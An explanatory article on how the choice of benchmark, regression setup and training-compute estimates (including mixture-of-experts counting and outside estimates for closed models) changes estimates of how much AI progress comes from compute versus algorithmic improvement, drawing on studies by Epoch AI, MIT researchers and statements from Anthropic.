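# How the choice of benchmarks changes estimates of how much AI performance is due to compute

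## How a benchmark score is divided between compute and algorithms

Large language models improve for two broad reasons. Developers use more computation to train them, and they find better architectures, training methods and data. Both changes have gone on together for more than a decade, and researchers have tried to estimate how much of the improvement comes from each. Most measure performance by a model's score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so their estimates depend partly on which benchmark they choose. Forecasts of AI progress assume some view of this split, and so do laws that single out models by the amount of computation used to train them.

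Researchers call improvement at fixed training compute "algorithmic progress", though it includes gains from better data as well as better algorithms. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI suspects that the term is a misnomer, because better data may account for most of these gains.

### Training compute and scaling laws

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Many developers keep the figure secret. Outsiders estimate it from the number of parameters N, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and the number of tokens D, the word fragments in the training text:

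C ≈ 6 × N × D

The factor of six is a rule of thumb. For each training token, making a prediction takes roughly two operations per parameter, and calculating how each parameter should change takes about four more. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens therefore takes about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

This estimate covers only one training run. It leaves out earlier experiments, the compute a model uses to answer questions, and the compute used for any larger model whose outputs the model was trained on, a technique called distillation. It therefore understates the compute behind such a model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) excluded distilled models from its estimate of algorithmic progress for this reason.

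A scaling law is a formula, fitted to data, that relates performance to scale. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting the next token, falls as a power law in compute, with an exponent of 0.057 in one version of the fit. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.057), or about 0.88. Because equal multiplications of compute give equal proportional reductions in loss, researchers plot compute on a logarithmic scale.

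The same training compute, 6ND, can produce different losses, because a developer can use it to train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) calls the combination with the lowest loss compute-optimal. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) point out in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that Meta trained its Llama 3 models on the same text whether they had 8 billion or 405 billion parameters. Returns to compute seemed to level off at the top of the range, and when the researchers adjusted for the uneven growth in model size and text, a single straight-line slope fitted their models better.

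### Scores and log-odds

Loss can keep falling by small proportions for a long time, but a benchmark score cannot rise above 100%. Scores tend to follow an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. Ho and colleagues explain that this is because a model scores near zero on a test that is much too hard for it and near the maximum on one that is much too easy, while in between its score rises roughly in step with its ability.

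To straighten the S-curve, researchers convert the score p into log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has about 1, 88% about 2 and 95% about 3. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, remark that a rise from 94.99% to 99.99% is far more impressive than one from 89% to 94%, though each is five points. The first rise adds 6.3 to the log-odds and the second adds 0.7. Blind guessing earns 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, so researchers often rescale such scores to make guessing count as zero before they take log-odds.

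### The regression and the compute factor

With log-odds on one axis and the logarithm of compute on the other, a basic regression has three terms:

log-odds = a + β × log₁₀(compute) + δ × (later period)

The last variable is 1 for models released after some date and 0 for earlier ones. The compute slope β is the gain in log-odds from each tenfold increase in training compute, among models of the same period. δ is how much better a later model does than an earlier one with the same compute, and the intercept a sets the starting level. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses a regression of this kind, with more periods and terms for individual developers.

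Log-odds are an awkward unit for algorithmic progress, so researchers convert δ into compute. Suppose an early developer wants to match a later model that used compute C, and has only the old methods. By what factor M must the developer multiply the compute? The two sides have to give the same log-odds:

a + β × log₁₀(M × C) = a + β × log₁₀(C) + δ

The terms a and β × log₁₀(C) cancel, which leaves β × log₁₀(M) = δ, and so

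M = 10^(δ/β)

On a graph, the regression gives two parallel lines, one for each period. The vertical gap between them is δ, and the horizontal gap is log₁₀(M), where M is the compute factor. For the same δ, steeper lines have a smaller horizontal gap, and this is one way the choice of benchmark affects the estimate of M.

On two hypothetical tests, A and B, later models beat earlier ones of equal compute by the same amount, δ = 0.5. Scores depend twice as strongly on compute on test A (β = 1) as on test B (β = 0.5). Between the two periods, the leading developer increases compute 100-fold, or two tenfold increases.

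| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute slope β | 1 | 0.5 |
| Algorithmic gain δ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Compute factor M | 3.2 | 10 |
| Gain from 100 times the compute | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Total gain in log-odds | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Compute's share of the gain | 80% | 67% |
| Score, starting from 30% | 84% | 66% |

Both columns have the same models and the same algorithmic gain in log-odds. A researcher using test A would report that better methods were equivalent to 3.2 times the compute, while a researcher using test B would report 10 times. The estimate is higher on test B because its slope is lower, so it takes more compute to match the same gain.

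Compute's share can also be written without β. If compute grew by a factor of G, its share is log₁₀(G) / (log₁₀(G) + log₁₀(M)). The share therefore depends on how much compute grew. If the developer had increased compute only 10-fold, with the same improvement in methods, compute's share would have been 67% on test A and 50% on test B.

The regression uses only compute and a date, with no direct measure of algorithms. δ therefore includes everything else that made later models score higher at equal compute, such as better architectures, cleaner data, and training aimed at the kind of question in the benchmark.

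### Where the measure came from

Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, introduced the practice of measuring progress in neural networks by how much compute it saves. Computer scientists had long judged sorting methods by how much computation they need for a fixed task, and the two researchers applied the same idea to image recognition. They tracked the compute needed to train a network to match AlexNet, a 2012 network whose top five guesses included the correct label for 79.1% of ImageNet pictures. By 2019, this took 44 times less compute than in 2012, a halving every 16 months.

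Hernandez and Brown acknowledged that their estimate of the efficiency gain depended on the target accuracy and the task. AlexNet had reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training images. If training had stopped there, they would have calculated a 30-fold gain. The choice of task mattered more. On a translation benchmark, they found a 61-fold reduction in compute in only three years. They also thought their method understated progress, because it measures only the gains made after a system first reaches the target and misses whatever breakthrough made the target reachable.

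The same paper multiplied the growth in compute by the efficiency gain from better methods and called the product effective compute. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold and methods became 25 times more efficient, so effective compute grew 7.5-million-fold. By the share formula above, physical compute accounts for about 80% of that growth.

Later studies fitted a statistical model to many systems instead of using a single target. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) did this for ImageNet and found that better algorithms had mattered about as much as more compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) applied the approach to text and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of prediction error halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, a nearly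 threefold reduction each year.

### Three questions that sound alike

The question "How much of AI progress is due to compute?" can mean at least three things, and much of the apparent disagreement about it comes from confusing them.

One question is why some models in a collection score higher than others. The answer depends heavily on which models are in the collection. If a researcher gathers a hundred models released in the same month, release date can explain none of the differences between their scores, however fast methods are improving from year to year, but compute may explain most of them if the models vary greatly in size.

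Another question is what raised the top score over time. This concerns only the frontier, the best-performing models at a given date, and the growth of their compute enters the calculation directly, as in the worked example. Frontier developers have usually bought much more compute each year, so compute tends to get a large share of the gain. If their compute stopped growing, its share of any further gain would fall to zero, whatever the slope.

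The remaining question is how far the compute needed to reach a given score has fallen. The compute factor M is one answer. A more direct method is to track the model that reaches the score with the least compute at each date. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), does this for models from 2023 to 2025 and estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. Ho and colleagues' 2024 paper estimates a threefold yearly reduction, but the two figures are not directly comparable. MIRI's covers later years, includes training after the pretraining stage, and is based only on the most compute-efficient models at each date, whereas a regression also averages over ordinary models.

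In the worked example, the same data for test B show that compute accounts for two-thirds of the frontier's rise and that a later developer can match the old top score with a tenth of the old compute. Mertens and colleagues answer each of the three questions separately, which makes it easier than in most studies to tell what each number measures.

### R² and Shapley values

For a whole collection of models, the usual measure is R², the fraction of the variation in scores that a regression accounts for. It compares the sum of the squared distances between the actual log-odds and the regression's predictions with the sum of the squared distances between the actual log-odds and their average. If the first sum is 40% of the second, R² is 0.6. In the main regression of Mertens and colleagues, R² is 0.53, so compute, period and developer leave nearly half the variation among their models unaccounted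 for.

Dividing R² between causes is harder because the causes overlap. Suppose that in one dataset compute alone gives an R² of 0.50, release date alone gives 0.30, and the two together give 0.60. The separate figures add up to 0.80, which is 0.20 more than the combined figure. That 0.20 could be credited to either cause, since newer models also tend to use more compute.

A Shapley decomposition, a method from cooperative game theory, divides the overlap by averaging. It adds the variables to the regression one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one raises R². Compute adds 0.50 if it enters first and 0.30 if it enters second, for an average of 0.40. Date adds 0.30 or 0.10, for an average of 0.20. The two averages sum to the full R² of 0.60, so compute's share of the explained variance is two-thirds. Entering compute first would put its share at 83%, and entering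 date first would put it at 50%. Splitting the overlap evenly is a reasonable convention, but it can't be derived from the data.

Researchers also use Shapley values to divide the improvement between two particular models, which is closer to the question about the frontier. Ho and colleagues did this with perplexity, the exponential of the loss. Larger models and more data accounted for 59% of the predicted improvement from a 2012 recurrent network (an older design) to a 2016 one, and 93% of the predicted improvement from a 2018 transformer (the design that underlies today's language models) to GPT-3. A Shapley share is hard to interpret without knowing whether it divides the R² of a collection of models or the improvement between two models and, if the latter, which two.

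### Why compute and release date are hard to separate

The most persistent problem in this literature is that training compute and release date rise together. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. If every model sat exactly on that trend, the base-10 logarithm of compute would rise by 0.61 each year, and a researcher could work out a model's compute from its release date.

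Suppose log-odds on some benchmark rise by 0.8 a year. With a slope of 1, compute supplies 0.61 of that and better methods supply 0.19, for a compute factor of about 1.5 a year. With a slope of 0.5, compute supplies 0.31 and methods supply 0.49, for a compute factor of nearly 10 a year. Both versions fit the data perfectly, and adding more models on the same trend, however many, would not distinguish them.

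Models that depart from the trend toward larger models over time, such as small ones released late or unusually large ones released early, help separate the effect of compute from that of algorithms. A researcher makes this point in a LessWrong discussion of *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, but adds that techniques for large models often do worse than older methods when scaled down, and that few people work on making small training runs as good as possible. The off-trend models may therefore be poor examples of what current methods could do, which would make compute look more necessary than it is.

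Another remedy is to estimate the slope from models trained with the same methods. Ho and colleagues (2025) took families of models, each trained by one developer with one recipe at several sizes, measured the slope within each family, and used it to estimate how methods had improved across all models. This removes the correlation between compute and date, but the result then depends on a few families and on the assumption that their slope holds for other developers' models.

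Even with a varied dataset, estimates can be biased because developers choose how much compute to use. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) treats this as a standard omitted-variable problem. If the developers with the best methods also train on the most data, the regression attributes some of the gains from methods to scale and underestimates algorithmic progress. It can also overestimate progress, because a developer with superior methods may lead the market with a modest dataset and see no reason to train on more. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% when the hidden quality of methods and dataset size had a correlation of 0.5, and as 93% when the correlation was −0.5.

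Some evidence suggests that estimates from published models overstate algorithmic progress. The exponent that describes how loss falls with more data is around 0.37 in controlled experiments, but around 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimates from published models. The compute factor is calculated by dividing by this exponent, so an exponent that is too low inflates algorithmic progress. Whitfill roughly calculates that the 2024 paper overstated the rate about ninefold, but does not rely on that number because the two sets of results could differ for many other reasons. The gap does show how large the error could be when compute is not assigned at random.

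### What depends on the split

How much a slowdown in compute spending would slow AI progress depends on how much algorithmic progress relies on compute. Whitfill and colleagues assume that the pace of algorithmic progress depends on compute because researchers need it for experiments. They estimate the effect on the evaluation group METR's time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes half the time. On their assumption, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. Under OpenAI's own projections of its spending, agents that can do one-month tasks would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay would be much shorter if researchers kept finding new ideas without more compute, or if AI systems soon supplied them.

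Legal compute thresholds have a related problem because they are fixed in FLOP, while the capability that a given amount of compute can produce keeps rising. If the compute factors of tests A and B were yearly rates, a score that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ after two years by test A and after one year by test B. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported California's AI safety law SB 53, and it now recommends 10²⁵.

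Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements of their models. In reply, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan, a co-author of the 2020 scaling laws and now Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Pretraining loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn, among other things, to write code and solve science problems.

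## The case that compute explains most of the gain

People who hold this view accept that training methods have improved quickly, but argue that developers have increased training compute even faster, so most of the rise in the best models' scores comes from larger training runs. Some insiders disagree. Kaplan, for example, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated in recent years. The statistical case for compute comes mainly from two studies that share a co-author, Neil Thompson of MIT. The older study measures how well models predict text, and the newer one uses a test of knowledge and reasoning.

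### Predicting text, 2012 to 2023

For their 2024 paper, Ho and colleagues gathered results for more than 400 language models on two collections of Wikipedia articles and on Penn Treebank, an older collection consisting largely of newspaper text. They could use a little over 200 of these results, partly because many papers left out a model's size or the amount of training text. They began with a scaling law in which a model's loss L has two parts. One shrinks as the number of parameters N grows, and the other shrinks as the number of training tokens D grows:

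L = A / N^α + B / D^β

To account for better methods, they multiplied N and D by factors that grow at a constant rate each year. A later model then performs like an older one with more parameters or more text. Because compute is 6 × N × D, the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the two factors' growth rates. The researchers compared about 90 versions of this model by how well each predicted results left out of the fit. In their preferred version, nearly all the algorithmic progress consisted of needing less text, which could equally reflect better text or better use of it.

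Together, the versions imply that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months. Ho and colleagues calculate that better methods were worth a 22,000-fold increase in compute from 2014 to 2023, while compute itself grew about a million-fold over the same period. By the share formula, compute accounts for 58% of the combined growth.

Their Shapley analysis attributes more of the gain to compute. Across pairs of well-known models, bigger models and more text account for 60–95% of the predicted improvement, and algorithms account for the rest. Compute's share is 76% from a 2012 recurrent network to GPT-3, and 95% from a 2018 transformer to GPT-2. Ho and colleagues found no sign that algorithmic progress slowed after 2018, so they think compute's share is higher for later pairs mainly because developers began to spend much more on compute.

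Estimates of how long the compute requirement takes to halve are very uncertain. Ho and colleagues first gave a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months, and in the published version a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months. Physical compute doubled roughly every six months over the period, so if the compute requirement halves every T months, compute's share of the combined growth is T / (T + 6). That share is 25% at two months, 57% at eight and 79% at 22. Compute is the larger contributor by this measure only if the halving time is longer than six months, and the preferred version of the model put it at 6.1. Ho and colleagues are sceptical of the fastest rates in their interval, but they also write that the Shapley results only weakly support a larger role for compute.

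The calculation also assumes that the effects of compute and methods can be separated. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer was worth a 9.6-fold increase in compute, or nearly two years of algorithmic progress. They add that this figure may understate the transformer's importance if it also made training on much more compute worthwhile. In that case, some of the gain that the analysis assigns to compute also required a better algorithm.

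### A knowledge test and 809 models

Mertens and colleagues studied the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question and subjects from law to physics. Most of the scores come from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts models whose weights anyone can download. The researchers added scores for closed models and some of the largest open ones, and developers reported a number of these added scores themselves.

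The leaderboard does not list training token counts, so the researchers searched for them in developers' papers and web pages. They found figures for 211 base models, which underlie 770 models on the leaderboard. For a fine-tuned model (a base model trained further for a particular purpose), they usually used the base model's token count. Many entries in the dataset therefore have the same compute but different scores.

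Their regression has a compute slope of 0.789. Models from the last period, July 2024 to March 2025, score 0.692 higher in log-odds than models of equal compute from the first, October 2022 to September 2023. Dividing one coefficient by the other gives the compute factor for shared progress, the improvement common to all developers:

M = 10^(0.692 / 0.789) = 10^0.877 ≈ 7.5

The slope has a standard error of 0.192. With the same period coefficient, the factor would be about 14 if the slope were one standard error lower and about 5 if it were one standard error higher.

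The estimated gain of 7.5 times is uneven over the period. The coefficient for the middle period, October 2023 to June 2024, is 0.702, so the regression shows a nearly eightfold gain by then and none afterwards. Among the 122 models from ten major developers, the factor for the whole period is only 2.2, and its coefficient is not statistically distinguishable from zero. These estimates vary too much to use as a yearly rate of algorithmic progress.

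The regression also estimates how efficiently each developer uses compute, which is the "secret sauce" of the paper's title. Relative to small developers, Microsoft's models perform as if they had about 60 times the compute, and DeepSeek's as if they had 2.3 times. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are around 10 times, but their standard errors are too large to establish any advantage over small developers.

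### How compute can explain both 32% and 88%

Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores. Developer and period together explain another 21%, and the remaining 47% is specific to individual models. Among models from the major developers, compute explains 45% of the variation.

Mertens and colleagues report much higher shares for the best model of each period. The share is 77% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, released in 2023, and 88% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), a summary from the researchers' own group, puts the share at 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier.

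The two sets of figures are compatible because they divide different quantities. The 32% is a share of the spread in scores across the whole collection, where many models are about the same size and differ mainly in how they were fine-tuned. If ten models share a base model and the dataset lists the same compute for each, compute cannot explain any of the differences among their scores. Such differences are large. Even after the regression accounts for developer and period, the major developers' models at the 90th percentile of efficiency use compute 41 times as effectively as those at the 10th.

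The frontier figures, by contrast, describe individual models with exceptionally large training runs. By the paper's estimates, GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B. That difference outweighs a 41-fold difference in efficiency, although efficiency matters a great deal between models of similar size.

### From Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5

The rise between these two models is easier to interpret than either percentage. After adjustment for guessing, Llama 2 70B scored 30.2% and GPT-4.5 scored 84.6%. In log-odds, that is a rise from −0.84 to 1.70. The regression divides it as follows, with compute as a base-10 logarithm of FLOP:

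| Component | Calculation | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | 0.789 × (27.6 − 23.9) | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | 0.692 − 0 | +0.7 |
| Developer | 0.805 − 0.535 | +0.3 |
| Model-specific | What remains | −1.3 |
| Total | 1.70 − (−0.84) | +2.5 |

The rounded components add up to 2.6, and scaling alone exceeds the full increase. The regression predicts that Llama 2 70B would have scored about 89% with its own methods and GPT-4.5's compute. With its own compute and the improvements in the shared-progress and developer rows, its predicted score would be about 53%. Better methods would have raised the score considerably, but much less than the extra compute.

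The model-specific row cancels nearly half of the scaling gain. The coefficients imply that Llama 2 70B scored as well as a typical Meta model of its period trained with 13 times as much compute, while GPT-4.5 scored only as well as a typical OpenAI model trained with a quarter of GPT-4.5's estimated compute. Mertens and colleagues conclude that GPT-4.5 is less efficient by OpenAI's standards than Llama 2 70B is by Meta's. The row's negative value could also mean that GPT-4.5 used less compute than the dataset assumes, or that extra compute raises scores less at the top of the range than a single slope implies.

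The 77% and 88% are shares of each model's performance, not of the rise between them, so they depend on where one starts counting compute. Both percentages follow from the published coefficients if the count starts at about 10¹⁸ FLOP. Starting at 10²¹ FLOP would lower them to 62% and 84%. The result for GPT-4.5 would change little, but the apparent growth in compute's share would double, from 11 to 22 percentage points.

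### The compute estimate for GPT-4.5

OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4.5 or the amount of text it trained on. Mertens and colleagues took estimates for 16 models, most of them closed, from LifeArchitect.ai. Its *Models Table* lists GPT-4.5 at 4.5 trillion parameters. Training a model of that size with 10^27.6 FLOP would use nearly 150 trillion tokens.

Such estimates can be accurate. Alan D. Thompson, who compiled the table and is not the Thompson of the MIT studies, estimated in February 2025 that xAI's Grok-3 had 3 trillion parameters, and xAI's chief executive gave the same number that November. The estimates can also be far off. The table's entry for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 has changed from 300 billion parameters to 3 trillion. When Epoch AI listed models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, it also found that several developers had published too little for a direct estimate.

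Some compute estimates may also be circular. Thompson's estimate for Grok-3 drew on both xAI's chip count and the model's benchmark results. If an estimator assumes that a model with high scores must be large, a regression that uses the estimate will reproduce that assumption. With only 16 such models among 809, circularity can hardly explain the overall slope, but it matters much more for a comparison that ends with one of them.

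If the estimate for GPT-4.5 were ten times too high, about 0.8 log-odds now assigned to scaling would belong in the model-specific row. Scaling would still contribute 2.1 log-odds, three times as much as shared progress.

Compute's estimated share of the gain also depends on the starting model. Llama 2 70B had the highest score in the dataset for the first period, but OpenAI had already released a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Epoch AI lists the original GPT-4 among the models known to have used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, at least 12 times as much as Llama 2 70B. Compute therefore grew at most 400-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, compared with 5,000-fold from Llama 2 70B. With the paper's factor of 7.5 for shared progress, the share formula attributes 81% of the combined growth to compute when starting from Llama 2 70B and at most 75% when starting from GPT-4. If the figure for GPT-4.5's compute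 is also ten times too high, the share falls to 65%. Compute remains the larger contributor in all three calculations, but its share is below 80–90% in the two that start from GPT-4.

### DeepSeek V3 and the parameters that count

Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that the LifeArchitect estimates are very uncertain, but used them because the dataset would otherwise lack important frontier models. They report that scaling remained the main source of frontier growth when they repeated the analysis on the 793 models that do not depend on these estimates.

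The top model in this smaller dataset is DeepSeek V3, an open-weight Chinese model from December 2024 that scored 73.2%. The appendix gives its improvement over Llama 2 70B as +1.5 from scaling, +0.7 from shared progress, −0.3 from the developer and −0.7 from model-specific factors. These add up to +1.2, but the printed total is +2.5, the same as for GPT-4.5. The correct total is +1.8, the increase in log-odds when a score rises from 30.2% to 73.2%. The model-specific entry also seems to be wrong, because the main regression's coefficients give about −0.1 for it. With that value, the components add up to +1.8.

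With those corrections, scaling supplies about four-fifths of the rise, which agrees with the paper's conclusion. But the compute figure for DeepSeek V3 has a more serious problem. The model is a mixture of experts, a design that splits much of the network into parts and uses only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula 6 × N × D gives different results for the two parameter counts:

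- All parameters: 6 × 671 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 6.0 × 10²⁵, or 10^25.8 FLOP
- Active parameters: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴, or 10^24.5 FLOP

The paper's figure of 10^25.8 matches the estimate that counts all parameters. Inactive parameters perform no operations on a token, so the estimate that counts only active parameters is much closer to the compute DeepSeek used. The paper's figure is too high by a factor of 18.

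A mixture of experts is designed to get the benefit of a large model while using only some of its parameters at each step. Counting every parameter wrongly attributes that algorithmic saving to compute. The table below shows the rise from Llama 2 70B to DeepSeek V3 as printed, then with the arithmetic corrected, and then with active parameters only. The last column keeps the paper's other coefficients.

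| Change in log-odds | As printed | Arithmetic corrected | Active parameters only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | +1.5 | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Model-specific | −0.7 | −0.1 | +0.9 |
| Total | +2.5 | +1.8 | +1.8 |

The share of the rise due to scaling falls from about 80% to about a quarter. This calculation is rough, because correcting every mixture-of-experts model in the dataset would also change the slope and the other coefficients. Still, the lower share removes most of the support this check gave the main result. The high compute figure may also help explain why DeepSeek, known for cheap training, appears so much less efficient than Microsoft.

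The estimate for GPT-4.5 could have the same problem. *Models Table* counts all the parameters of a mixture of experts, and OpenAI has not said whether GPT-4.5 is one. If it is, its training compute would be lower than the estimate, perhaps by a large factor.

### Smaller models with the same score

Mertens and colleagues claim a dominant role for compute only at the frontier. They also tracked the smallest model that scored at least 15% on MMLU-Pro after adjustment for guessing. Among the major developers, the compute needed fell 50-fold, from 10^23.1 FLOP for Google's Flan-UL2 to 10^21.4 for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. The regression attributes the saving about equally to shared progress, a factor of 7.5, and to Nvidia's advantage over Google, a factor of about 10. The product of these factors, about 75, exceeds 50 because Minitron scored higher, 18.0% against 16.6%.

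This comparison leaves out much of the compute. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a model with 15 billion parameters and retraining the result on 94 billion tokens, with the larger model as a teacher. The retraining took about 10^21.4 FLOP, which is all the compute the paper counts for Minitron 4B. Nvidia had trained the larger model on 8 trillion tokens, which takes about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, several times more than Flan-UL2 took. The 50-fold fall therefore shows how little compute a developer needs to make a small model once it has a large one, not that a developer starting from nothing could reach 15% with a fiftieth of the compute.

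When the researchers included small developers, the compute needed fell about 8,000-fold. This figure is better evidence about the best case than about the general rate of progress, because the minimum depends on the single most efficient model in the collection. Efficiency varies so much between models that a larger collection will usually include a more efficient one, even if typical methods have not improved. Training aimed at the test could also lower the minimum.

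Neil Thompson's slides, *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, draw on Ho and colleagues' estimates to explain how compute can drive the frontier while cheap models catch up. They put yearly growth at 2.8-fold from algorithms, 1.4-fold from better hardware and 3.6-fold from higher spending. Hardware and spending together multiply compute by about five each year, which is 61% of the combined growth. Thompson compares a developer that spends $1,000 every year with one that starts at $1,000 and spends 3.6 times as much each year. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms. The gap between their models widens at first, then narrows because each further increase in compute reduces the loss by less.

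Mertens and colleagues infer that no company or country is likely to keep a lead at the frontier without better access to compute than its rivals, and that frontier progress may slow significantly if compute grows more slowly than it has. They also expect existing capabilities to spread through cheaper models, including to people who would misuse them.

### Robustness checks and reasoning models

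Mertens and colleagues tested whether their results depended on the form of the regression. When they replaced the three periods with quarters, and then with a smooth time trend, they found almost the same division of the variance. Using other curves to convert scores also changed the results little, and the mathematics test MATH Level 5 gave a similar result at the frontier.

They also let the slope differ between periods, since better methods might make each unit of compute more productive instead of adding a fixed gain at every scale. The slope rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.77 and then 0.80. The increases were not statistically significant, and the researchers concluded there was no evidence of a changing slope. But the increases are smaller than their standard errors, so the test could easily have missed a real change.

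These checks make it unlikely that the result comes from an arbitrary choice of time periods. But they all use the same compute figures, so they cannot detect errors in how the researchers counted mixture-of-experts models or in outside estimates of closed models' sizes.

The analysis also excludes reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Mertens and colleagues left out ten of them, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no data on answering compute, the operations a model uses to produce an answer. Without those data, the analysis would understate the compute behind a reasoning model's score. When the researchers included the ten models, the division of variance across the whole collection stayed the same. Frontier progress became less dependent on scale, but scaling remained the largest factor. The exclusion matters more now than in early 2025 because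 most leading models released since then are reasoning models.

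## The case that algorithms explain most of the gain

People who hold this view accept that training runs have grown enormously, but they think methods have improved even faster, especially since 2024. They think outsiders miss this partly because outsiders overestimate how much compute developers used for the newest models. Many of their best examples are reasoning models, which Mertens and colleagues left out of their main analysis.

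### Frontier models below 10²⁶ FLOP

Kaplan, who can see Anthropic's private records, is better placed than most to judge how much of the gain comes from algorithms and how much from compute. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports Kaplan's argument that algorithmic progress has been fast enough to account for most of the recent growth in capabilities, so a model's total training compute is now a poor guide to its ability. Most of the 2026 Claude models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, many of them far less, and public estimates had typically been too high. These totals include reinforcement learning, according to a clarification from McCandlish relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

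A rough calculation gives the claim some support. Training the original GPT-4 took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so a Claude model trained with less than 10²⁶ used less than ten times as much. GPT-4 scores 126 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. The lowest-scoring Claude model from the first seven months of 2026 in Epoch AI's table is Sonnet 4.6, at 152. A less than tenfold increase in compute would therefore have to explain a gain of at least 26 points.

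Meta's model families suggest how much scores rise with ten times the compute. Every model in a family was trained on the same text, so ten times the parameters means ten times the compute. Llama 2 70B scores 15 points higher than Llama 2 7B, and the Llama 3.1 models gain about 8 points for each tenfold increase. If Anthropic's models gained at similar rates, compute would account for at most 8 to 15 of the 26 points. The rest is not necessarily due to algorithms, because the newer models also write much longer answers.

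Anthropic's statement covers only "most" of its models. Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong commenter who replied to backslashN, thinks the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The statement also leaves out the compute used for any larger model that was distilled into a smaller one, which Nesov suspects happened in one case. Anthropic has not disclosed how much each new method contributed, as 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) points out, so outsiders cannot check whether algorithms accounted for most of the gain. The company also has an interest in reporting low totals, because it cites them when it argues that lawmakers should not rely on compute alone.

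Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Kaplan's claim about algorithms concerns the size of the training run that produces a given model. A developer might find a better method only after many experimental runs, and a regression would then attribute to the method a gain that also required a lot of compute. Still, Kaplan thinks that as AI makes research more productive, a developer could stay at the frontier without any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP.

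### What an overestimate does to a regression

Outside estimates of training compute can be far off. Nesov, who works partly from chip counts, prices and likely profit margins, had guessed that Anthropic used about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train its Opus 4 models, assuming 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter. After Anthropic's announcement, Nesov lowered these assumptions to 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter. The new guess is about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, using the formula 6 × N × D, where N is the number of active parameters and D is the total number of training tokens. This is about a quarter of the old guess.

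If researchers overestimated every model's compute by the same factor, the estimated split between compute and algorithms would not change. With compute on a log scale, every point would move right by the same distance, so only the intercept of the fitted line would change.

The split does change if they overestimate only the later models. Suppose they put each later model's compute at k times its true value. The regression then becomes

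log-odds = a + β × log₁₀(estimated compute) + (δ − β × log₁₀(k)) × (later period)

The slope β stays the same, but the coefficient for the later period falls by β × log₁₀(k), so researchers get a compute factor of M / k instead of M. Their estimate of compute growth rises from G to k × G. A threefold overestimate therefore cuts estimated algorithmic progress to a third and triples estimated compute growth.

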